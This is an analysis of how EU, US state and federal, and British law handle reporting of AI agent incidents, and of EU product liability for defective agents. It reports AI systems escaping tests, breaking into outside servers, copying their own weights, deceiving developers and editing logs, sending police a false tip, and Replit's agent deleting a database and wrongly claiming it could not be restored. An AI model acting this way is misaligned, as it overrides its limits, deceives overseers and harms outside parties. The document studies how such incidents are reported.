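An agent that controls an insulin pump and delivers ten times the right dose harms the patient directly. The word "indirectly" adds cases in which an agent causes harm through a person or another machine. If a hospital's triage agent ranks a man with a heart attack as non-urgent, a nurse relies on the ranking, and the man dies in the waiting room, his death still counts. Most agents act through email, databases and other software, so the physical harm they cause will usually be indirect.

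The kinds of harm are less clear. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has heavily criticised this. For agents, "property" may be the hardest to interpret, since the Act doesn't specify whether it includes a deleted database or money sent to the wrong account. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), reports that the European Commission's draft guidance lists the significance of the damaged property and the permanence of the damage as factors. Under that test, deleting a database probably doesn't count as serious harm if engineers restore it from a backup the same evening. For environmental harm, the draft relies on older EU directives that presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems.

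Point (c) may be the broadest, because it is the only one without the word "serious". The GDPR protects a fundamental right, so a high-risk agent that leaks personal data could cause a serious incident even if nobody loses money or is physically harmed. But the leak must involve an infringement, such as inadequate security.

*AI Act Incident Notification* raises the problem that providers decide whether an incident is serious enough that they must report it, so the authority won't hear about those they judge too minor.

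### High-risk systems

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so the rules for general-purpose models and the rules for AI systems can both apply to it.

An agent is high-risk if its intended purpose matches a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or triaging emergency patients. It can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Most AI systems fit neither description. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of them would face no requirements.

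Under Article 25, a company that uses a general office agent to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, even if the agent's original provider described it only as a general office tool. The company would then have to report serious incidents itself, which many operators probably don't expect.

Amendments the EU adopted in July 2026 may take some agents out of the high-risk class. Certain systems are high-risk because they are "safety components". According to the amending regulation, a system has a safety function only if its provider intended it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and systems intended solely for automation, convenience or efficient service have none. A company that sells an agent for cutting costs on an electricity grid could try to rely on this, even though a mistake by the agent might black out a city.

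For systems that are high-risk, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. It must do so as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page, which reproduces the law, gives these outer limits:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states;
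- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for any other serious incident.

The reporting deadline runs from when the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A deployer that waits a week before telling the provider may therefore use up much of the provider's time to report. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. In the triage case, the provider would have to report as soon as it suspected that the ranking had contributed to the man's death, but its first report would not have to explain why the system ranked him as it did.

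The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A well-meaning engineer could break this rule by retraining the triage agent on the first night.

The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. National authorities must also tell the Commission about every serious incident immediately, whether or not they have acted on it. Article 73(9) limits reporting to incidents under point (c) for providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

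Nobody is likely to file such a report soon. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the postponed high-risk obligations start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, a delay of 12 months. Article 73 had a start date of 2 August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has no practical effect until the rules on those systems apply. Some agents may remain outside the Act for longer. Before the postponement, the Commission explained that the Act would cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their providers significantly modified them.

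The Act also required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission consulted on a draft from 26 September to 7 November, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as a way to hold providers accountable and as an early warning system that should let authorities spot harmful patterns. Until December 2027, authorities will have to look for patterns in agent failures without these reports.

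### The most powerful models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold, and can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding.

Article 55 requires the model's provider to keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, along with possible corrective measures. This duty applies only to the provider, so a bank that runs an agent on another company's model has no duty to report under Article 55, even if the agent causes a serious incident.

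The Act doesn't say how many days "undue delay" means, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. Independent experts drafted the Code with input from companies and other groups. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the law. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate.

Commitment 9 of the Code sets the same deadlines as Article 73 for the listed harms: two days for disruption to critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for the rest. It adds a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model, including one in which the model copies its own weights to an outside computer. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. While the incident remains unresolved, the company must update the AI Office at least every four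 weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The report has to cover the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and a root cause analysis. It should also include any pattern of related near misses. Few other parts of EU law give an AI company a reason to tell a regulator about near misses, but this one applies only after a serious incident has occurred.

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Companies may still hesitate because the body that receives the report can also fine them, as under the GDPR.

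These duties have applied since August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the July amendments did not defer them. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. But it has already sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

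Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pretraining run (the first and longest stage of training) as one model. An agent released in 2026 under a new name could therefore contain a model that still has the later deadline, and outsiders can't always tell whether it does.

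The AI Office will also receive some of the reports on high-risk systems. The July amendments added Article 75(1a), which sends it reports from the providers it directly supervises. These include companies that build an agent on their own model and providers of systems built into very large online platforms or search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If a model's developer and a start-up each built an agent on that model, the same flaw could cause both agents to fail. The developer would report to the AI Office and the start-up to a national authority, so the two bodies will need to compare their reports.

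### Models still under test

Companies test their models hardest before releasing them, and some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened in those tests. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 applies to incidents before a model's release. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the AI Office's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic as the first case to raise this question.

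The argument against a duty to report is simpler. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point. Article 55 places its duties on providers of models on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank CEP, concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points to the same gap.

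In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Bastians and Herbosch conclude that OpenAI had to report the incident at Hugging Face, but that future incidents may not be reportable.

The Commission interprets the Act as covering a model under test in two cases. First, under the rule about pretraining runs, it would treat a new version of a model that a company already sells as the same model, which is already on the market. Second, it considers a company to have placed a model on the market if the company's internal use of it is essential for providing a product or service to others in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. A developer that relies on an unreleased model to run its customer service may therefore have placed that model on the market without selling access to anyone.

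The sceptics are probably right if the model comes from a new pretraining run and the company has only tested it, because neither argument helps in that case. Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory. An agent that escapes onto the internet during a laboratory test fits the exception badly.

The Commission's interpretation doesn't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject it. A company would be unwise to rely on the court doing so, because the AI Office will apply the interpretation until a court rules otherwise. Under this interpretation, whether an escape is reportable may depend on when the company started a pretraining run, which has little to do with how dangerous the escape was. Küsters notes that independent air accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified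 operations, and wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents from testing. The Commission could sensibly do this in the Code or in new guidance.

### A breach without a listed harm

The other dispute is about events in which an agent breaks a rule or gets past a barrier but causes none of the four harms. For example, an agent that enters another company's servers, reads a few files and leaves may not have seriously harmed anyone's health or property.

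The Commission interprets Article 55 as covering serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", as well as the harms in Article 3(49). Its examples are theft of the model's weights, a model copying its own weights elsewhere, and cyberattacks. It justifies this interpretation by linking incident reports to the article's duties to protect the model against intruders and to assess and reduce systemic risks.

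It is unclear whether "cyberattacks" includes attacks that the model carries out. The duty to protect the model suggests that the term means attacks on the developer. The duty to reduce systemic risks suggests that it also covers attacks by the model, since the Act is meant to control the risk of a model breaking into other people's systems. The broader interpretation makes more sense, because an AI Office that learned only of attacks on developers would miss the incidents it most needs to understand. A strict lawyer could still object that Article 3(49) is a closed list, and that the Commission can't add to it by publishing answers on a website.

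| Invented event | Commission's interpretation | Strict reading of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A released model's agent corrupts patient records, and a patient suffers serious injury | Report | Report |
| A released model copies its weights to an outside server, and nobody comes to harm | Report | No report |
| A released model lies to its testers about a task, with no effect outside the laboratory | No clear duty | No report |
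| A model from a new pretraining run, used only in tests, enters another company's servers | Probably no report | No report |

A case from the spring of 2026 resembles the third event, except that its effects reached the outside world. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and exchanged messages there for two months, in about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody stole anything and nobody has shown measurable harm, so the Code has no obvious deadline for reporting it. OpenAI called the episode misalignment and filed a report with the Commission. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. The Commission also would not disclose when it received the report, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

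In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Until the Commission sets a threshold for misbehaviour that causes no listed harm, companies will decide for themselves which of these cases to report, and those that report out of caution will look worse in public than those that don't.

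### Harm between several agents

Critics of the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 say it assumes that a single AI system causes each incident, and so misses harm that arises from interactions among several agents.

For example, an ambulance service might use a dispatch agent from one company while the local hospitals use triage agents from another. The dispatch agent sends ambulances to the hospital with the shortest queue. Each time several ambulances set off for the same hospital, its triage agent raises the estimated waiting time, and the dispatch agent redirects them. A patient dies before reaching a hospital, even though both companies' agents worked as designed.

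The words "directly or indirectly" are broad enough to cover both contributions to the death. In practice, however, each provider has to look for a link between its own system and the death without the other's logs, and each may conclude in good faith that the other's agent was to blame. The ambulance service is more likely to notice the pattern, and as a deployer it would have to tell the provider and the authority.

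The critics are therefore right about the guidance, but the law probably doesn't need to change. The Commission could tell providers to report whenever their system may plausibly have contributed to an incident, and to name the other systems involved. The authority could then match the providers' reports.

An incident may also go unnoticed when all the agents come from one provider. The agents on the German wiki all belonged to OpenAI, but outside researchers found them before the company's monitoring did. The AI Office now has a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and another for complaints about AI systems it supervises. These tools may be its best chance of hearing about an incident that the provider has missed or decided not to report.

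## Reporting a safety incident in the United States and Britain

In Europe, the AI Office can require reports from the developers of the most powerful models. In the United States, individual states set such requirements. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that have not yet taken effect.

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A hospital that runs an agent on somebody else's model has no duty under SB 53 to report safety incidents.

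### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" in four clauses, three of which require actual harm. The wording below comes from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, a public collection of AI legislation.

California's clause on model weights covers any unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury, whether or not a human thief was involved. An agent could therefore trigger it by copying its own weights to an outside server. If a criminal group found the copy and used it to attack a hospital, and a patient died, the event would qualify. But months may have passed by then, and the developer may not connect the death with the copy. Until someone is hurt, the developer owes California no report under this clause, even though it has lost control of the weights.

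**Catastrophe.** This clause covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material one that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
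- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

An unsupervised agent that stole $1.1 billion from a payment network would qualify even if nobody was hurt, but one that stole $900 million probably wouldn't. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count. Destroyed data may well count, because property includes intangible property, though this is less clear under the EU AI Act.

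The definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If a faulty payment tool turned an agent's correct instruction into a billion-dollar transfer, the developer would have a good argument that it did not have to report the incident.

Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, and the injury need not be serious. If an agent that directs warehouse robots ignores an order to stop, and a robot breaks a worker's wrist, the model's developer should report it. It is less clear whether the developer should report the same injury if the agent misread a floor plan and sent the robot down an occupied aisle, but would have stopped if told to. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so the developer could plausibly call this an ordinary mistake. It is also unclear whether a hijacked agent counts,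 since its developer has lost control of it to somebody else.

The requirement of death or injury suits the disaster agency that receives the reports, and it spares developers from reporting every leaked file. But it fits badly with the legislature's reasons for the law, which include keeping authorities promptly informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Agents act mostly through software, so the early signs of a dangerous one are likely to be stolen passwords, evaded monitors and intrusions that injure nobody.

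The **deception** clause doesn't require harm. The model must deceive its developer, not just a customer or a stranger, and must do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The manner of the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which refers back to the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. An agent that edits its logs to hide that it used too much computing time has deceived its developer, but it would be hard to show that this made a catastrophe more likely. The case would be much stronger if the agent edited the logs to hide a copy of its own weights.

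The clause also excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers test their models by tempting them to cheat and conceal, and without the exclusion the most thorough testers would have to file the most reports. But the exclusion arguably doesn't apply if a model feeds false data to the monitoring system during a test of hacking skill, because that test isn't designed to elicit deception of the developer. Since much depends on the purpose of the test, a developer has an incentive to describe it broadly afterwards. The best evidence of the purpose is a test plan written beforehand.

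### Who receives the report in California

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. A developer that has notified the police should still file with the Office of Emergency Services, because the law does not clearly excuse it from doing so.

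The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more can file an amended report. The office must review each report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect the developer or order a fix. Reports are exempt from public records requests, but from January 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary.

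Only the state's attorney general can sue over a missed report, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. It applies only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

California can also learn of incidents in other ways. Members of the public may report them, which matters in the warehouse case because the owner would know about the broken wrist well before the model's developer did. However, the office doesn't have to review those reports. Large developers must send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their company has broken the law.

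An incident that a large developer doesn't have to report may still lead to a lawsuit. The developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the risk of a model getting around oversight. If an agent escapes because the developer skipped a check it had promised, the attorney general could sue over the skipped check, even though the escape met none of the four clauses.

### Proposals to change SB 53

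The breakouts of summer 2026 prompted OpenAI to ask California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

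OpenAI's proposal is valuable mainly because it adds a new kind of reportable event, and less because it covers an earlier stage of development. SB 53 already covers some internal incidents, and its reporting form includes questions about them. Constantin reports that the breakout at Hugging Face didn't trigger the law. A rule limited to death, injury and catastrophe would probably have missed it even if the model had been on sale. OpenAI's wording would cover an agent that breaks into a company's servers and could read the company's secrets, even if nobody was hurt.

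The test is still narrow because it requires both a security bypass and a threat to confidential information. It would probably exclude the case in which Anthropic's model filed incomplete visa applications on a State Department website, because the model used a public form. It would also exclude an agent that broke into a server and deleted files without being able to read them. A broader test could cover any significant action that affects an outsider and that the agent was not instructed to take. That would produce more reports, but the Office of Emergency Services could sort them by severity.

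In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose evidence that public bodies can check. But they conclude that California will need to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they say the state must decide early how to triage that information. Hoefer notes that GovAI, a research organisation, has recommended that reporting regimes also cover near misses.

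SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. This required review does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which the 2026 breakouts showed to be too narrow.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially California's definition but give developers much less time.

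| State | Reporting duty starts | Usual deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Probably January 2028 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

The Illinois law probably takes effect in 2028, though sources disagree. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 for the core requirements, and Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers moved the date from 2027 to 2028 before passing the bill. Fischer and Presta give the start of 2027.

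When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. California gives developers 15 days from discovery of the incident. Illinois gives them 72 hours from when they learn facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If a developer hears on Monday that one of its agents may have injured a patient, and confirms it on Friday of the next week, the Illinois deadline may have passed on the first Thursday, while the developer could argue that California's 15 days began only when it confirmed the injury.

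An Illinois report contains the same few facts as a Californian one, and the public can file one too, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, three times California's maximum.

Illinois will also require independent audits of large developers, which no other state does. The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain any deviations, and the state receives a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. Developers make the first decision about whether to report their own incidents, so audits are a useful check. An auditor who reads the incident logs may find an event that the company wrongly decided not to report. But an audit can't change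 the definition of a reportable incident. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold that the three states share, so even a diligent auditor might have found no missing reports.

### The federal channels

The federal government has two separate projects on incident reporting, and neither yet rests on a clear legal duty.

The voluntary October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include notifying government, coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly. According to Hoefer, the document creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with all three agencies.

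The agencies' ordinary work is a reasonable guide to what each can do with a report. NIST's centre for super intelligence, in the Department of Commerce, develops standards, so it can make the most use of a report that explains how an agent got past a control. The NSA deals with national security systems and defence contractors. CISA handles attacks on critical infrastructure and civilian government, so it is the obvious agency to call if an agent has broken into a power company. A developer that isn't sure can send the same factual account to all of them.

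The agencies don't describe a control incident consistently. In its press release, the NSA (2026) describes these incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Under the practices, an incident may or may not affect an external party. A company that read only the press release might not report an agent that disabled its monitors inside a sealed test environment. The definition in the practices is the better one to follow, because the agencies wrote it jointly and based the rest of their advice on it.

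Even a developer willing to report incidents can report only those it notices. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to researchers at frontier companies, hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone and recommend outside auditors.

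AI incidents can take months to detect. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, Hoefer writes, and the police criticised the delay. Even a 72-hour reporting deadline, if it ran from detection, would have shortened only the time between detection and notification.

The other project belongs to the White House. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force formed in October, announced that developers must immediately report any incident with their models and promptly repair the damage, according to Hoefer. At its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. In early November, Hoefer described that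 process as still being built. The legal basis for the reporting requirement is weaker than the word "must" implies, but a company that depends on government contracts or goodwill may comply anyway.

The task force has taken on a broader subject than the three agencies, one that includes jailbreaks and attacks as well as uninstructed actions. A developer would therefore not have to establish the cause of an event before deciding whether it belonged there, which is an advantage in the first few days of an investigation. But two federal channels with different definitions could leave companies unsure whether a report to one is enough. The White House could solve this with little effort by accepting a single report and distributing it to the agencies.

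In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Fischer and Presta summarise as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. Controls may prevent some incidents and audits may uncover others, but neither replaces a deadline for telling the government or the victim. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

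### Britain

Britain has more technical expertise in government than most countries, but no general duty to report AI incidents. Reporting to the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is voluntary. With a developer's cooperation, the institute can test the model, try to reproduce the behaviour, advise ministers and publish what it learns. It can't set a deadline, compel a company to hand over logs, order a product off the market or impose a fine.

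The institute could investigate Mythos 5 partly because the incident happened in its own test, so it already had the records. If the same model had misbehaved inside a private company, the institute would have needed an invitation from the company.

The regulators that can require reports each have a particular subject:

- The Information Commissioner's Office receives notifications of personal data breaches.
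- The Health and Safety Executive receives reports from employers of deaths and certain injuries at work.
- The medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, receives reports of serious incidents from device manufacturers.
- Financial regulators expect the firms they supervise to tell them about significant problems.
- Regulators for sectors such as energy, transport and health receive reports of serious disruption to essential services under cybersecurity rules from 2018.

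These duties depend mostly on what happened and to whom, so they can apply without anyone deciding whether an agent was misaligned. If the warehouse were in Leeds and the worker's injury was serious enough, the employer would report it to the Health and Safety Executive. An inspector could examine the site and ban the use of the robots until they were safe, but would probably need the AI Security Institute's help to find out why the model had disregarded an order to stop. If the agent had instead escaped from a test in London and looked around a foreign company's server without accessing personal data, quite possibly no British regulator would be entitled to a report.

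On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. In September a parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

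That order makes some sense, since most frontier developers are American and many incidents cross borders. But an agreement between governments wouldn't by itself oblige a company to report anything to a British authority. Parliament could create a modest duty to notify the AI Security Institute without waiting for the G20, and the experience of receiving reports would help Britain negotiate the agreement.

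### Comparing the federal and state definitions

The federal definition of a control incident requires no harm outside the organisation, while the state definitions mostly require death, injury or catastrophe. But California's clause on model weights covers theft by an attacker, which the federal definition leaves out because it excludes actions that an attacker directed.

The table assumes that each event involves a frontier model.

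| Event | Federal control incident? | Critical safety incident in California? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment and looks around an outside server, with no attacker and no damage | Yes, if significant | No, unless it also met the deception clause |
| A model sends the police a false tip that nobody asked for | Yes, if significant | No |
| A warehouse agent disregards an order to stop, and a robot breaks a worker's wrist | Yes | Yes |
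| An attacker's hidden instructions make the same agent injure the worker | No | Arguably, as loss of control |
| A thief steals a model's weights and uses them in an attack that kills someone | No | Yes |

A developer therefore has to apply both definitions. A finding of prompt injection may exclude an event from the federal category, but the developer may still have to report it to California.

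The difference could matter if California tries to combine the two systems. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the state's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but any failure to follow it would violate California law, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on the companies that chose it. The October practices would be a poor candidate for designation on their own, because a developer could follow their definition exactly and never report a theft of its model's weights that resulted in death.

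## Treating the failure as a product defect

An authority that receives an incident report mostly wants to limit the damage or find out whether a company obeyed the rules. A person injured by an agent usually wants compensation and generally has to sue for it, sometimes years later. Under product liability law, the court considers whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. The claimant doesn't have to establish whether the agent was hijacked, badly programmed or misaligned.

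### Europe's new rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive now treats software, including AI systems, as a product, however customers access it. It therefore covers an agent that people use only through a website, although the Cyber Resilience Act may not. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for defects in that software.

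The main defendant is the manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that this includes a firm that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand. If a defective model made the agent dangerous, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the agent's manufacturer or the model's developer. An operator that only uses an agent it bought isn't a manufacturer, so a claim against it needs a different legal basis, such as negligence.

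EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and some will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the governing coalition announced that week that the law had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company. Judges there must interpret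 existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not be enough for software to count as a product.

Products already on the market stay under the 1985 law, but a substantially modified product counts as new. An email assistant launched in 2025 would probably remain under the old law through routine updates. If its maker later let it unlock customers' front doors, the new law would probably apply, because the change creates a hazard that the original risk assessment is unlikely to have covered.

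### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court asks what the public at large is entitled to expect and considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements, the effect of other connected products and any ability to keep learning after sale.

The directive's introductory notes come close to describing an alignment failure. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A developer will therefore gain little by arguing that nobody told the agent to do what it did. Warnings can't make an unsafe product safe, so a notice that the AI sometimes makes mistakes won't be enough. The test is about safety, not usefulness, so an agent isn't defective just because it writes dull reports.

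Manufacturers have a defence if even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. For most products that means knowledge at the time of sale, but for an agent that its maker can still update, it also includes what became known while the maker kept that control. Research published in 2027 could therefore count against the maker of an agent launched this month. The well-publicised breakouts of 2026 have made it hard to argue that nobody could know agents evade limits. According to Reed Smith, Finland will not allow the defence.

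### Getting at the evidence

An injured person has almost none of the records that an investigator needs. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court may require the company to present this evidence in an understandable form, which for an agent might mean a readable timeline instead of raw logs. Disclosure must be proportionate, and judges can restrict who sees trade secrets.

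The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these applies:

- the company fails to disclose evidence it was required to disclose;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, which can include rules on keeping logs;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

Another presumption also covers very complex cases. If a claimant would have excessive difficulty proving the defect or its link to the damage, they only have to show that the defect or the link is likely. Someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works to establish that difficulty. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

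A claimant may therefore win even if the records an investigator would need to confirm a control incident are missing. But a company can disclose only what it has, and a person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The developer's copy of the prompts will usually be gone by the end of that period, so the claimant's lawyer should ask immediately for it to be preserved.

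### Which losses count

The directive covers only some kinds of loss, and only when a human being suffers them. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that German consumers will be able to claim for lost data, but not for data they use at work. The rule for physical property is more generous, because it excludes only things used exclusively for work.

| Invented event | Compensation under the directive? |
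|---|---|
| An agent controlling an insulin pump gives an overdose | Yes, including for medically recognised psychological harm |
| An agent deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes, for the financial loss, including the cost of recovery |
| An agent deletes the photographs, but a free backup exists | Usually nothing, because there is no financial loss |
| An agent overheats and destroys a laptop used for both work and home | Yes, for the laptop |
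| The same laptop held a freelancer's client files | Not for the files |
| An agent sends someone's savings to the wrong account | No, because this is purely financial loss |
| An agent publishes someone's medical records | Not for the privacy violation alone, though the GDPR may allow a claim |

The exclusion of purely financial loss matters a lot for agents because many are meant to buy things and move money. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan makes customers bear losses from its AI agent. The directive bars contract terms that limit liability for the losses it covers, but not terms that make customers bear purely financial losses.

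### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it himself.

If the same thing happened to a European user of an agent first sold after 8 December 2026, the agent would be a product, and there would be a good argument that it was defective. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", which is useful evidence of what a customer may expect. The company also began separating test databases from live ones automatically. A later improvement doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, but a judge could reasonably ask why the separation had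 been missing.

Replit could answer that the user was partly to blame. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already explained that a rollback reverses database changes. A court can reduce compensation if an injured person's carelessness contributed to the damage, though it seems harsh to call someone careless for believing the product's own message about recovery.

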